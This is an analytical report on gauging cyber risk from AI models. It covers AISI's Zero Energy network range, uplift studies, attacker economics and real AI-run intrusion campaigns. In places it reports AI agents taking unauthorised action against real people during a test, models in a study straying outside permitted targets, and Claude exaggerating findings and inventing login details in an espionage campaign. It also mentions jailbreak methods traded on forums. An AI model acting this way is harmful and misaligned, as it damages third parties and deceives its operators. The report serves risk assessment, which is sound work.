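AISI built its next range, "Zero Energy", to remove some of these weaknesses. It was designed to test whether models can find an attack path in a network "with no intentionally planted route to compromise" (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its design.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz describes three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. The company's administrators use a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on each machine looks for attacks. Tarn has nothing like this. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research systems but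 gave no hints about how to do it. Recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password counted as proof.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so models went from failing every time to succeeding every time within a few months. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. News coverage often quoted 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, but those figures describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and the median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

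A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But an 80% success rate would still be very useful to an attacker, so the uncertainty makes little practical difference here.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit on AISI's short tasks. Under that limit, AISI would have stopped a typical run before it finished and recorded a failure.

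AISI was particularly struck that the models designed experiments to test their own hypotheses about the hardened services, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. This matters for risk because defenders can prepare more easily for known techniques than for ones an attacker invents during the attack.

Zero Energy took five months to build and was saturated the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The success rate can't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost still can, since the newer model was nearly three times as fast.

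Some tests remain unsaturated, including Irregular's FrontierCyber, which sets challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the hardest class. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so difficulty for humans is only a rough guide to difficulty for models. The same doubt applies to time horizons, which depend entirely on how long tasks take people.

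### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection running, but no human or AI defenders to investigate alerts, lock accounts or disconnect machines. A model that acts conspicuously for 15 hours might be stopped sooner by a security team. Alias Robotics, a company that builds AI models for security work, reports that adding AI defenders to its own ranges cut attackers' success from 100% to between 0% and 55%. The company has an interest in that result, and the spread is too wide to give a usable estimate for another network. But it does suggest that a perfect score on an unwatched range can fall a great deal once defenders are added. The missing defenders matter more when assessing the risk to a large bank, whose staff watch its network around the clock, than to Tarn, which has no such staff.

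AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. They apply most directly to someone who has got around the safeguards or has permission to use a version with fewer of them.

The third problem was a fault in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with an internal foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. If a model could break in only 30% of the time and always succeeded after that, the whole attack would work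 30% of the time. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Until then, the result applies best to cases where an attacker already has a way in, such as an infected laptop.

The simulation also differed from a real network in smaller ways. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked patches from September onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but is also easier to search.

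Some of the gaps between the test and a real attack made the task harder for the models. They had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download new tools. AISI thinks that a better agent program, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill on this network, but the results are not a minimum success rate against real companies, because a real company may have defenders.

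### Does capability measure risk?

Some researchers think that even realistic tests like these measure the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment normally has to establish what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad it would be. Testers identify something that could go wrong when they choose a task, and they learn part of what they need to know about how often it will happen by measuring how reliably a model does the task. The rest of the assessment depends on whether criminals adopt the technique and what they do with it.

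They list four things that encourage attackers to adopt AI: lower costs, the ability to attack many victims at once, little need for skill, and a good chance of getting past defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in. A capability test mostly helps estimate one factor in the four-factor formula, the chance of success. It gives little information about the other three: the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

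Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT made such a model available to the public in November 2022. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group found that phishing rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses. If losing that service reduced phishing and ChatGPT didn't noticeably increase it, then writing the emails was probably not what held criminals back.

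The tests may even have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have no use for a model that writes flawless emails.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology, so the increase may come later. Their paper also dates from January 2025, before any model had completed one of AISI's expert-level tasks. A model that can run most of an intrusion does much of the skilled work for a criminal, which is a bigger help than writing an email.

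The newer ranges address several of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objections. They worried that a benchmark is only a stand-in for what attackers do. Zero Energy is still a simulation, but it requires a long chain of steps on a network with no planted route, so it is much closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle. They also noted that testers try only one agent program and that criminals might build a better one. That weakens any conclusion that a model is safe because it failed, but it doesn't weaken a result of 12 out of 12. They also asked for economic measures, and AISI now publishes the cost of each success. To calculate what an attacker saves when a success costs $168, an assessor would still need to know what human attackers would charge for the same job.

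The ranges provide much less evidence about the rest of the argument. AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection by people, and recovering a password does no damage in itself. A range also can't show whether criminals will bother to use the models. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026), the security practitioner Sanabria wrote that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges, and that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days while years-old flaws still earn them money. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to do the entire job. Zero Energy suggests that AI is close to that point, at least for attackers who already have a foothold.

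I think Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that nobody can determine the level of risk from a test score alone. But the scores are better evidence than they were in 2025. Failure on a short puzzle could mean that a model was harmless or just badly tested, while repeated success on a hardened network rules out the claim that current models lack the skill.

### What to record from a test

Two tests can both report that a model "solved" a task and mean quite different things by it. Before using a result to estimate harm, an assessor should write down the conditions. For AISI's tests, the record would look roughly like this:

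| | Short tasks | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Normally 10 per task | 10 per model | 12 per Astra model, one cut short |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens | Median use of 73.1 million tokens (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Tools given | Simple agent program | Standard agent program, Kali Linux and extra security tools | Kali Linux, no internet |
| Safeguards | Not given in the May post | Not given in the May post | Off |
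| Defences present | Vary by task | No active defenders | Hardened systems and automated protection, but no security team |
| Starting access | Direct access to the target | Foothold inside the network | No login details, but unintended access to internal services |

The number of attempts matters because testers count success in different ways. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once", according to Irregular. A model that succeeds on a task only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The at-least-once rate is useful for judging an attacker who can keep trying, but misleading for one who would be exposed by a single failure. The assessor should therefore record the number of successes, the total number of attempts, and any runs the testers excluded.

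Tools can change a result as much as the choice of model does. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. According to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, a cheap harness (the program that turns a model into an agent) then closed the gap. A ranking made with one harness may not survive a change to another. That is worth remembering when reading that open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, as they do in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

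The record of tools should include internet access, which affects safety as well as scores. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a challenge that the institute ran 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents this but removes resources that a real attacker would have.

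The record should start with the exact version of the model. Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones doubled between two checkpoints with the same name, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI later launched with tighter safeguards.

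## Estimating how many more people could attack

A model that can take over a hardened network for $168 does work that used to require a skilled intruder. It "lowers the barriers" to cybercrime by substituting cheap software for scarce human expertise, but it creates new attackers only if some people wanted to attack and lacked that expertise. To estimate the effect, an assessor has to work out what expertise the model replaces and how many would-be attackers lacked only that expertise.

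### What a model replaces and what it leaves

Suppose Tarn fires a driver, who then wants to steal its customer files and demand a ransom. The driver would have to find and exploit a flaw, move through an unfamiliar network and work out what went wrong whenever a step failed. People take years to learn to do this, but a model can now supply much of the skill.

The driver would still need much more, including a way to receive and spend the ransom without the police tracing it. The attack would have to run from computers and accounts that nobody could link to the driver. Some attempts will fail, so the driver would also need patience and a grudge strong enough to outweigh the fear of prison. A model can give advice about laundering money, but the driver would still have to find someone willing to do it.

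Research on criminal forums suggests that these other requirements matter a lot. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that many criminal businesses struggle to grow because of "boring" logistical work, such as administration, managing customers and turning proceeds into cash. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the fraud discussed on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. Criminals there mostly mentioned AI when discussing their capabilities. The later stages, "Execution" and "Extraction", contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000.

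### Newcomers and climbers

The scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, helps to separate two effects that both go by the name of lower barriers. The think tank RAND introduced the scale in 2024 to describe who might try to steal an AI model's parameters. Each level combines a type of operation with a rough size:

| Level | Type of operation | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
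| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About 10 experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies and similar institutions | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

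If the dismissed driver attacks Tarn with a model's help, the driver is a new attacker at OC1. If a model helps a lone professional who relies on stolen passwords to start breaking into well-defended companies, an existing attacker has moved from OC2 towards OC3 without assembling a team of ten. Only the driver adds to the number of attackers, but the professional may do far more damage.

Models also weaken the link between budget and skill that the scale relies on. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost well under the $1,000 limit for OC1, although few amateurs could take over such a network on their own. An assessor should therefore rate an operation by what it can achieve rather than by its cost.

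### Studies of people with and without a model

The ideal study would recruit people with no hacking experience, give a random half of them a model and compare how far each half got. Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 come close to this. Yu, Zhang and colleagues published the best one, *Beyond Automation*, in November 2026. They believe it is the first systematic study of how language models change human penetration testing.

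The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code, an agent program, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network with an outward-facing part and internal networks behind it. Experts then checked each reported weakness and scored its severity from 1 to 8.

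| | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Found a weakness on the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Strayed outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If the model had made no difference, a gap as wide as 13 to 3 would appear by chance in only about 3 of every 1,000 such studies. Using the model cost about $7.50 per participant, or about 5% of each participant's fee of roughly $150.

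Participants still helped by redirecting the model and telling it to keep going. When the researchers ran the same model without a person, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average participant in either group, but it never got into the internal networks. It spent its time on one application without success, while a participant in the same position told the model to try another and got further. Another participant's model reported that it had run out of options, but the participant told it to keep looking and it got in. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A stronger model might need less of this help, since both Astra models took over Zero Energy alone.

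The study is weaker evidence about beginners than about people moving from one skill level to the next. All 40 participants, including those without a model, broke into the outward-facing part of the network, which suggests that few of them were complete novices. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without a model. The results also come from only one network and one model.

There is very little evidence about true novices. The main test subject in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (February 2026) was the researcher, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four out of five capture-the-flag challenges with an AI hacking framework. That is impressive for a beginner, but it is the result of one technically trained person, and the study compared it with the results of human competitors, not with what the same person could do unaided. *Understanding Human-AI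 Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (February 2026) compared people using AI in a live contest with autonomous agents, so it doesn't isolate how much the AI added to each person's ability.

### Offenders caught using models

Cases from police and AI developers involve real crimes, but nobody can rerun them without the model. They also cover only the people who got caught.

The largest collection comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk actors now differ in "orchestration", meaning how well they combine many steps into one operation, rather than in technical skill. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, the least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This narrow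 gap is consistent with models making up for missing skill, but a count of techniques doesn't show how well anyone used them. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* also notes that Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail to assess, so people who tried one thing and gave up may be missing.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes cases that look more like attackers moving up to a higher level of skill. CyberScoop mentions one in which Chinese undergraduates ran an "exploit foundry", and summarises the report as finding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. That seems too strong as a general claim, because state agencies also have money, time and protection from arrest, which AI models don't provide.

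Amazon described an attacker who seems genuinely low-skilled. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*, this person or group used AI tools to get past a common type of firewall, then stole password databases from several victims and tried to infect their backups. The attacker gave up on better-defended targets and looked for easier ones. Amazon concluded that the advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

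A case in Seoul, in which AI made existing attackers much busier but didn't create new ones, shows why an assessor should check an offender's history. In October 2026 police announced that they had caught a gang of seven that had taken 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The police said AI was lowering the barrier to entry, but the alleged leader, who had no degree in computing, had spent three years carrying out practice attacks at a security company. According to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, the gang had also been breaking into companies for almost a year before it began to use AI heavily in late August. It then hit 60 victims in little more than 40 days.

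It also did little for the gang's income, even though stealing the data had become easy. The gang demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, but only one paid, and it paid just 300,000 won (about $230). Police arrested five accomplices between July and September and caught the alleged leader on 15 October.

Some attackers aren't after money. In July 2026, Japanese authorities accused a 15-year-old of using ChatGPT to write software for an attack on the film company Bandai Namco Filmworks, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). People who only want to cause damage, such as by deleting accounts, don't have to launder money. They face fewer obstacles besides a lack of skill, so a model probably turns a larger share of them into attackers than of people who want money.

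### What an official assessment adds

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. In its account, skilled criminals lower the barrier for others by getting around the safeguards on AI models and selling the resulting tools as a service. This gives novices, hackers for hire and politically motivated hackers an uplift "from a low base", which the NCSC expected to help them mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

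Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind this judgement, and it includes no estimate of the number of new attackers. Part of it is also outdated, because the NCSC thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, and the Astra models have since come close to carrying one out in a test. The agency has more recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that doesn't show how many people are involved.

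### Could criminals already buy what they lacked?

For years, criminals without much skill have been able to buy or rent what they needed. In *ransomware as a service*, a core group builds the software and rents it to affiliates, who attack victims and share the ransoms with the group. *Cybercrime is for everyone* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes one such group, KillSec, which charged a joining fee, a deposit and a percentage of each ransom. KillSec attempted about a thousand attacks, at least half of which apparently succeeded. Its alleged leader is 16, according to *16-year-old boy arrested for masterminding KillSec ransomware group* (Woollacott, 2026). O'Sullivan warns that nobody knows how skilled the boy is, but the business plainly didn't require every affiliate to be an expert.

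If services like this had already removed the need for skill, a model that supplies skill would add few attackers. Hughes and colleagues, whose advice to policymakers is "don't panic", make the best-documented case for this view. They collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, while people who could already program saved time. They found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability. When they extended the data to July 2026, they saw AI-assisted coding become normal on the forums, but mostly for generic programming. Newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful.

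Safeguards may explain part of this. Forum users reported that from late 2024, methods for getting around the main chatbots' restrictions usually worked for only a few days or a week, so beginners may have wanted a model's help and failed to get it. The number of beginners able to attack could rise quickly if capable models without effective safeguards became easier to obtain.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues partly tests the sceptical view. Both groups had Kali Linux and its ready-made attack tools, but only 3 of the 20 people without a model got into the internal networks, so having the tools was not enough for most of them. The test is partial because criminals can also buy things the participants couldn't, such as access to a network that somebody else has already broken into.

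The sceptical case is also weaker because the forum data stop on 10 July 2026, about seven weeks before the Seoul gang began using AI in earnest. The gang used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that carries out penetration tests autonomously. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2 in a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Someone who can take over a server this way has less reason to pay a joining fee.

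Hughes and colleagues accept that they could see only open forums, and that successful users may keep quiet or talk elsewhere. But they argue that if AI were transforming hacking, the forums would have filled with people selling AI hacking tools and guides. That expectation is reasonable for paid products, but people have less to sell when a tool is free.

The sceptics are probably right about fraud, phishing and other crimes for which cheap kits have long existed, but their case is weaker for breaking into company networks. Criminal services can also make models more dangerous. Someone who can rent ransomware and pay a launderer may lack only the ability to break in, which a model provides. As the market for the other services grows, so does the number of people who lack only that skill.

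### Counting the people who would attack

The number of people with access to a model is a poor guide to the number of attackers, since nearly all of them have no wish to rob a haulier. An assessor should begin with people who have a motive and ask what stopped them before. In its simplest form:

new attackers = people with a motive who don't yet attack × share held back only by skill × share who can get enough help from a model × share who go ahead

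Suppose an imaginary country has 10 million people who use AI models. In that country, 20,000 people would like to attack companies for money, and 2,000 of them already do. Among the other 18,000, some fear prison, some have no way to launder money and some earn more from simpler frauds. If one in six of the 18,000 lacks only skill, that leaves 3,000 people. Whether they can get enough help from a model depends on safeguards and on whether they can run an open-weight model. If half of them can, and two in five of those 1,500 go ahead, the country gains 600 attackers, a 30% increase from 2,000 to 2,600.

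This calculation should count only people who lack skill but have everything else they need to profit from an attack. Someone who also has no way to launder money still can't profit after a model has supplied the skill. The calculation should also exclude existing attackers. A criminal who stops renting a service and uses a model instead was already among the 2,000, and so was the equivalent of the Seoul gang's leader.

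Climbers need a separate count. Suppose that the same model lets 200 attackers move from OC1 to OC2 and 10 move from OC2 to OC3, and that all the newcomers enter at OC1:

| Level | Attackers before | Attackers after | Damage per attacker per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1,500 | 1,900 | £10,000 |
| OC2 | 450 | 640 | £100,000 |
| OC3 | 50 | 60 | £5 million |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,600 | |

The 600 newcomers add £6 million of damage a year, and the 200 who reach OC2 add £18 million. The 10 who reach OC3 add £49 million, about eight times as much as the newcomers. An assessor who counted only new attackers would miss more than 90% of the extra damage in this example. Newcomers could matter more with other figures, particularly if they attack in such numbers that victims have to wait for help.

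The least certain input is the share of people held back only by skill, which none of the studies or cases above measures. If it were one in three instead of one in six, the number of newcomers would double to 1,200. Interviews with members of criminal forums, which Hughes and colleagues recommend as a next step, could help narrow it down. Until then, an assessor should give a range for the number of new attackers and state which obstacles they assume a model removes.

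## Estimating how many more attacks would be run

A model can raise the number of attacks even if nobody new takes up crime, because it can let each existing attacker run more of them. In the four-factor formula, this is the number of attempts per attacker per year. To estimate it, an assessor has to work out what used to limit the number of attempts and how far a model removes that limit.

### One operator, many attacks

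The main limit on targeted intrusions used to be skilled people's time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that there are many trained attackers but far fewer than there are vulnerable companies, partly because technology firms pay well for the same skills. Criminals could already hit thousands of computers at once with automated tools, but those tools followed fixed rules. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can adapt to systems they have not encountered before. An attack tailored to one victim therefore needs much less of a person's time.

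Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) has some of the best public figures on how much human time an AI-run attack still takes. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. In another, the model took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of the model's work could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once.

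Agents also keep working when the operator is away. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who set up a team of agents that compromised thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems without an operator.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, meaning the hands-on work rather than choosing targets and approving major steps. If the operator's time is the only limit, and the remaining human work takes as long as before, then:

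increase in attempts = 1 / (1 − share of work automated)

The operator can run 5 times as many attacks at 80%, 10 times as many at 90%, and 20 times as many at 95%. The top of an "80 to 90%" range therefore implies twice as many attacks as the bottom.

The formula overstates the increase if successful attacks create more work for people. Suppose a criminal works 1,500 hours a year and each attempt takes 50 hours, which allows 30 attempts. Automating 90% of that work would allow 300 attempts if successes required no further work. But if each success takes another 40 hours of negotiating with the victim and laundering the money, the criminal can make about 259 attempts a year when 2% succeed. When 20% succeed, the criminal can make only about 115, because negotiating and laundering take up most of the year.

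### From a known flaw to an attack

Attackers can also make more attempts if they start sooner. Once a patch is public, they can use the flaw only from the day they have a working exploit until the victim installs the patch. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If Tarn's portal stays unpatched for 30 days, an attacker who needs three weeks to build an exploit has 9 days to use it, while one who needs a day has 29, about three times as long.

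A case from late August 2026 suggests that a day is realistic. Attackers had been exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on language models for its exploits went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one intrusion, the attackers gained administrative control of the network within minutes.

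Producing exploits faster doesn't guarantee that they work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). An assessor who counted published exploits would badly overestimate the number of usable ones.

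### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money can afford a lot of failures if each one is cheap. In its simplest form, an attack is worth attempting when:

chance of success × gain from a success > cost of the attempt

If an attack has a 2% chance of success, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average for each success. At $5,000 per attempt, a success has to bring in more than $250,000 to be profitable. If the cost falls to $50 per attempt, that threshold falls to $2,500, so the attacker can profit from victims worth a hundredth as much without becoming more skilful.

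The same formula gives the success rate an attacker needs to make a profit. Against a victim worth $10,000, an attempt that costs $5,000 has to work more than half the time, while one that costs $50 has to work more than 0.5% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. The $50 figure is invented, but it lies between the €2 that testers reported for an outdated server and the $168 reported for a hardened network.

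This reasoning applies best to criminals who don't care which victims pay. A spy who wants one ministry's files can't make up for a failure there by breaking into a different target, and each failed attempt may alert the ministry. Low success rates are therefore a bigger obstacle to targeted espionage than to bulk crime.

### Costs the example leaves out

The break-even formula ignores several things that a criminal has to pay for. Someone must build the attack system, check the model's results, negotiate with victims and launder the money. There is also the risk of prison, which Murphy and Stone think deters more attacks than a purely economic model would predict. A fuller version is:

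chance of success × (gain − cost of collecting it) > cost of the attempt + expected punishment

Suppose that collecting the money costs $2,000 per success, and that each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid. The expected punishment is then $100 per attempt, twice the cost of the $50 attempt itself. Together, these two costs raise the gain needed to break even from $2,500 to $9,500. For the $5,000 attempt, they raise it only from $250,000 to $257,000. The omitted costs can therefore affect who gets attacked when attempts are cheap, but they barely matter when attempts are expensive.

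The set-up cost per attempt falls as the number of attempts rises. A system that costs $20,000 to build adds $200 to the cost of each attempt if the criminal makes 100 attempts, but only $2 if the criminal makes 10,000. This favours large operations over people who try a few attacks and stop.

It is unclear whether AI will make attackers more or less likely to be punished. Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as reused code, file names and working hours. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many of these clues, which would embolden attackers. But current AI systems leave obvious traces, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), so criminals who rely on them may be easier to catch for now.

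### Small firms, clinics and councils

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that invest little in security, run old software and are slow to install patches. Such organisations are common. The UK government found that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

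Many of them have escaped serious attacks anyway, because skilled attackers had more valuable targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion even if its defences are poor. Spending little on security was therefore a fairly reasonable gamble, but it gets worse as attacks get cheaper.

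The table shows the attacker's average profit per attempt against four invented victims, using the invented costs above and a 2% chance of success in each case.

| Victim | Gain from a success | At $5,000 an attempt | At $50 an attempt | At $50 plus collection and punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large insurer | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $19,950 | $19,810 |
| Tarn Logistics | $40,000 | −$4,200 | $750 | $610 |
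| Town council | $15,000 | −$4,700 | $250 | $110 |
| Village clinic | $5,000 | −$4,900 | $50 | −$90 |

At $5,000, only the insurer is worth attacking. At $50, all four victims are, but the clinic no longer is once the extra costs are included. In reality, the insurer would probably be harder to break into than the clinic, which would make the small victims look more attractive than they do here.

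A criminal with limited time won't carry out every profitable attack. One with time for 30 attempts a year would use them all on insurers, which bring in far more per attempt than Tarn or the council. Small organisations become targets when attacks are cheap and the criminal has time left after attacking richer ones. Automation therefore matters more to Tarn than a fall in price alone, because it frees up the criminal's time.

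Attackers may also hold back because too much damage could force governments to respond. Murphy and Stone doubt that such restraint would last. More and more attackers would have to hold back at the same time, and attackers are poor at predicting how much damage they will cause. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, later said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

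What an attacker earns is also a poor guide to what victims lose. WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware attack in 2017, brought in only about $250,000 but caused more than $4 billion in losses, or at least $16,000 for every dollar paid. WannaCry was an extreme case, but an assessor shouldn't assume that an attack that earns little does little harm. Some attackers want disruption and don't need a profit, and such attackers may have been behind July's wave of attacks on American water facilities. Their gain is political, and the formula shows only that they can make more attempts if each one is cheaper.

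### What attackers have done so far

Three reports from 2025 and 2026 give unusual detail about real operations that relied heavily on AI. Anthropic's report describes the espionage campaign, which the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The security company Palo Alto Networks reports on a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek and whose files it found. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of agents.

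| | Espionage through Claude | DeepSeek campaign | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | Anthropic | Palo Alto Networks | Google |
| Targets | About 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies | Over 460, counting both manual and automated attempts | Mainly French media, entertainment and education websites |
| Work the AI did | 80 to 90% of tactical work | Choosing targets and attempting attacks in the automated part | Everything from studying a patch to running the attack |
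| Known success | A handful of intrusions | None in the automated part; 3 data thefts and control of 11 systems in the manual part | Stolen data on the attackers' server, but no published number of victims |

The espionage campaign had the highest known success rate. If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers broke into about 15% of their targets. But the group was well funded, and its operators chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to attack. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

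The DeepSeek campaign shows that an agent can automate much of the work of an attack without breaking into anything. In a recovered session from May 2026, the agent scanned 84 systems running one program, found nothing it could use, and then looked for a better target by itself. It located 25,209 Chinese systems running a second program, sampled about 100 and probed about 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent could not break into any of them. Palo Alto Networks estimates that the agent did targeting work in minutes that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand.

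Attacks that never succeed are unprofitable, however cheap each attempt is. The company argues that the agent came close to succeeding, because only particular settings on the targets stopped it. The agent's failures don't show whether its true success rate was too low to be useful or high enough to be profitable at $50 an attempt. If each of the roughly 124 systems had independently offered a 2% chance of success, the agent would still have failed against all of them about 8% of the time.

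Google's report describes a system that got results without human direction. The system, exploit_agent, watches for patches to popular web software, works out what flaw each one fixes, writes an exploit and launches it. Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Comments in the code suggest the operators speak Russian. Two months earlier, according to Riley, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Google also found attackers using other agent frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia, but those frameworks automated only individual steps of an attack.

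John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that most attackers are not using groundbreaking new techniques. They still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale", as Matthews reports.

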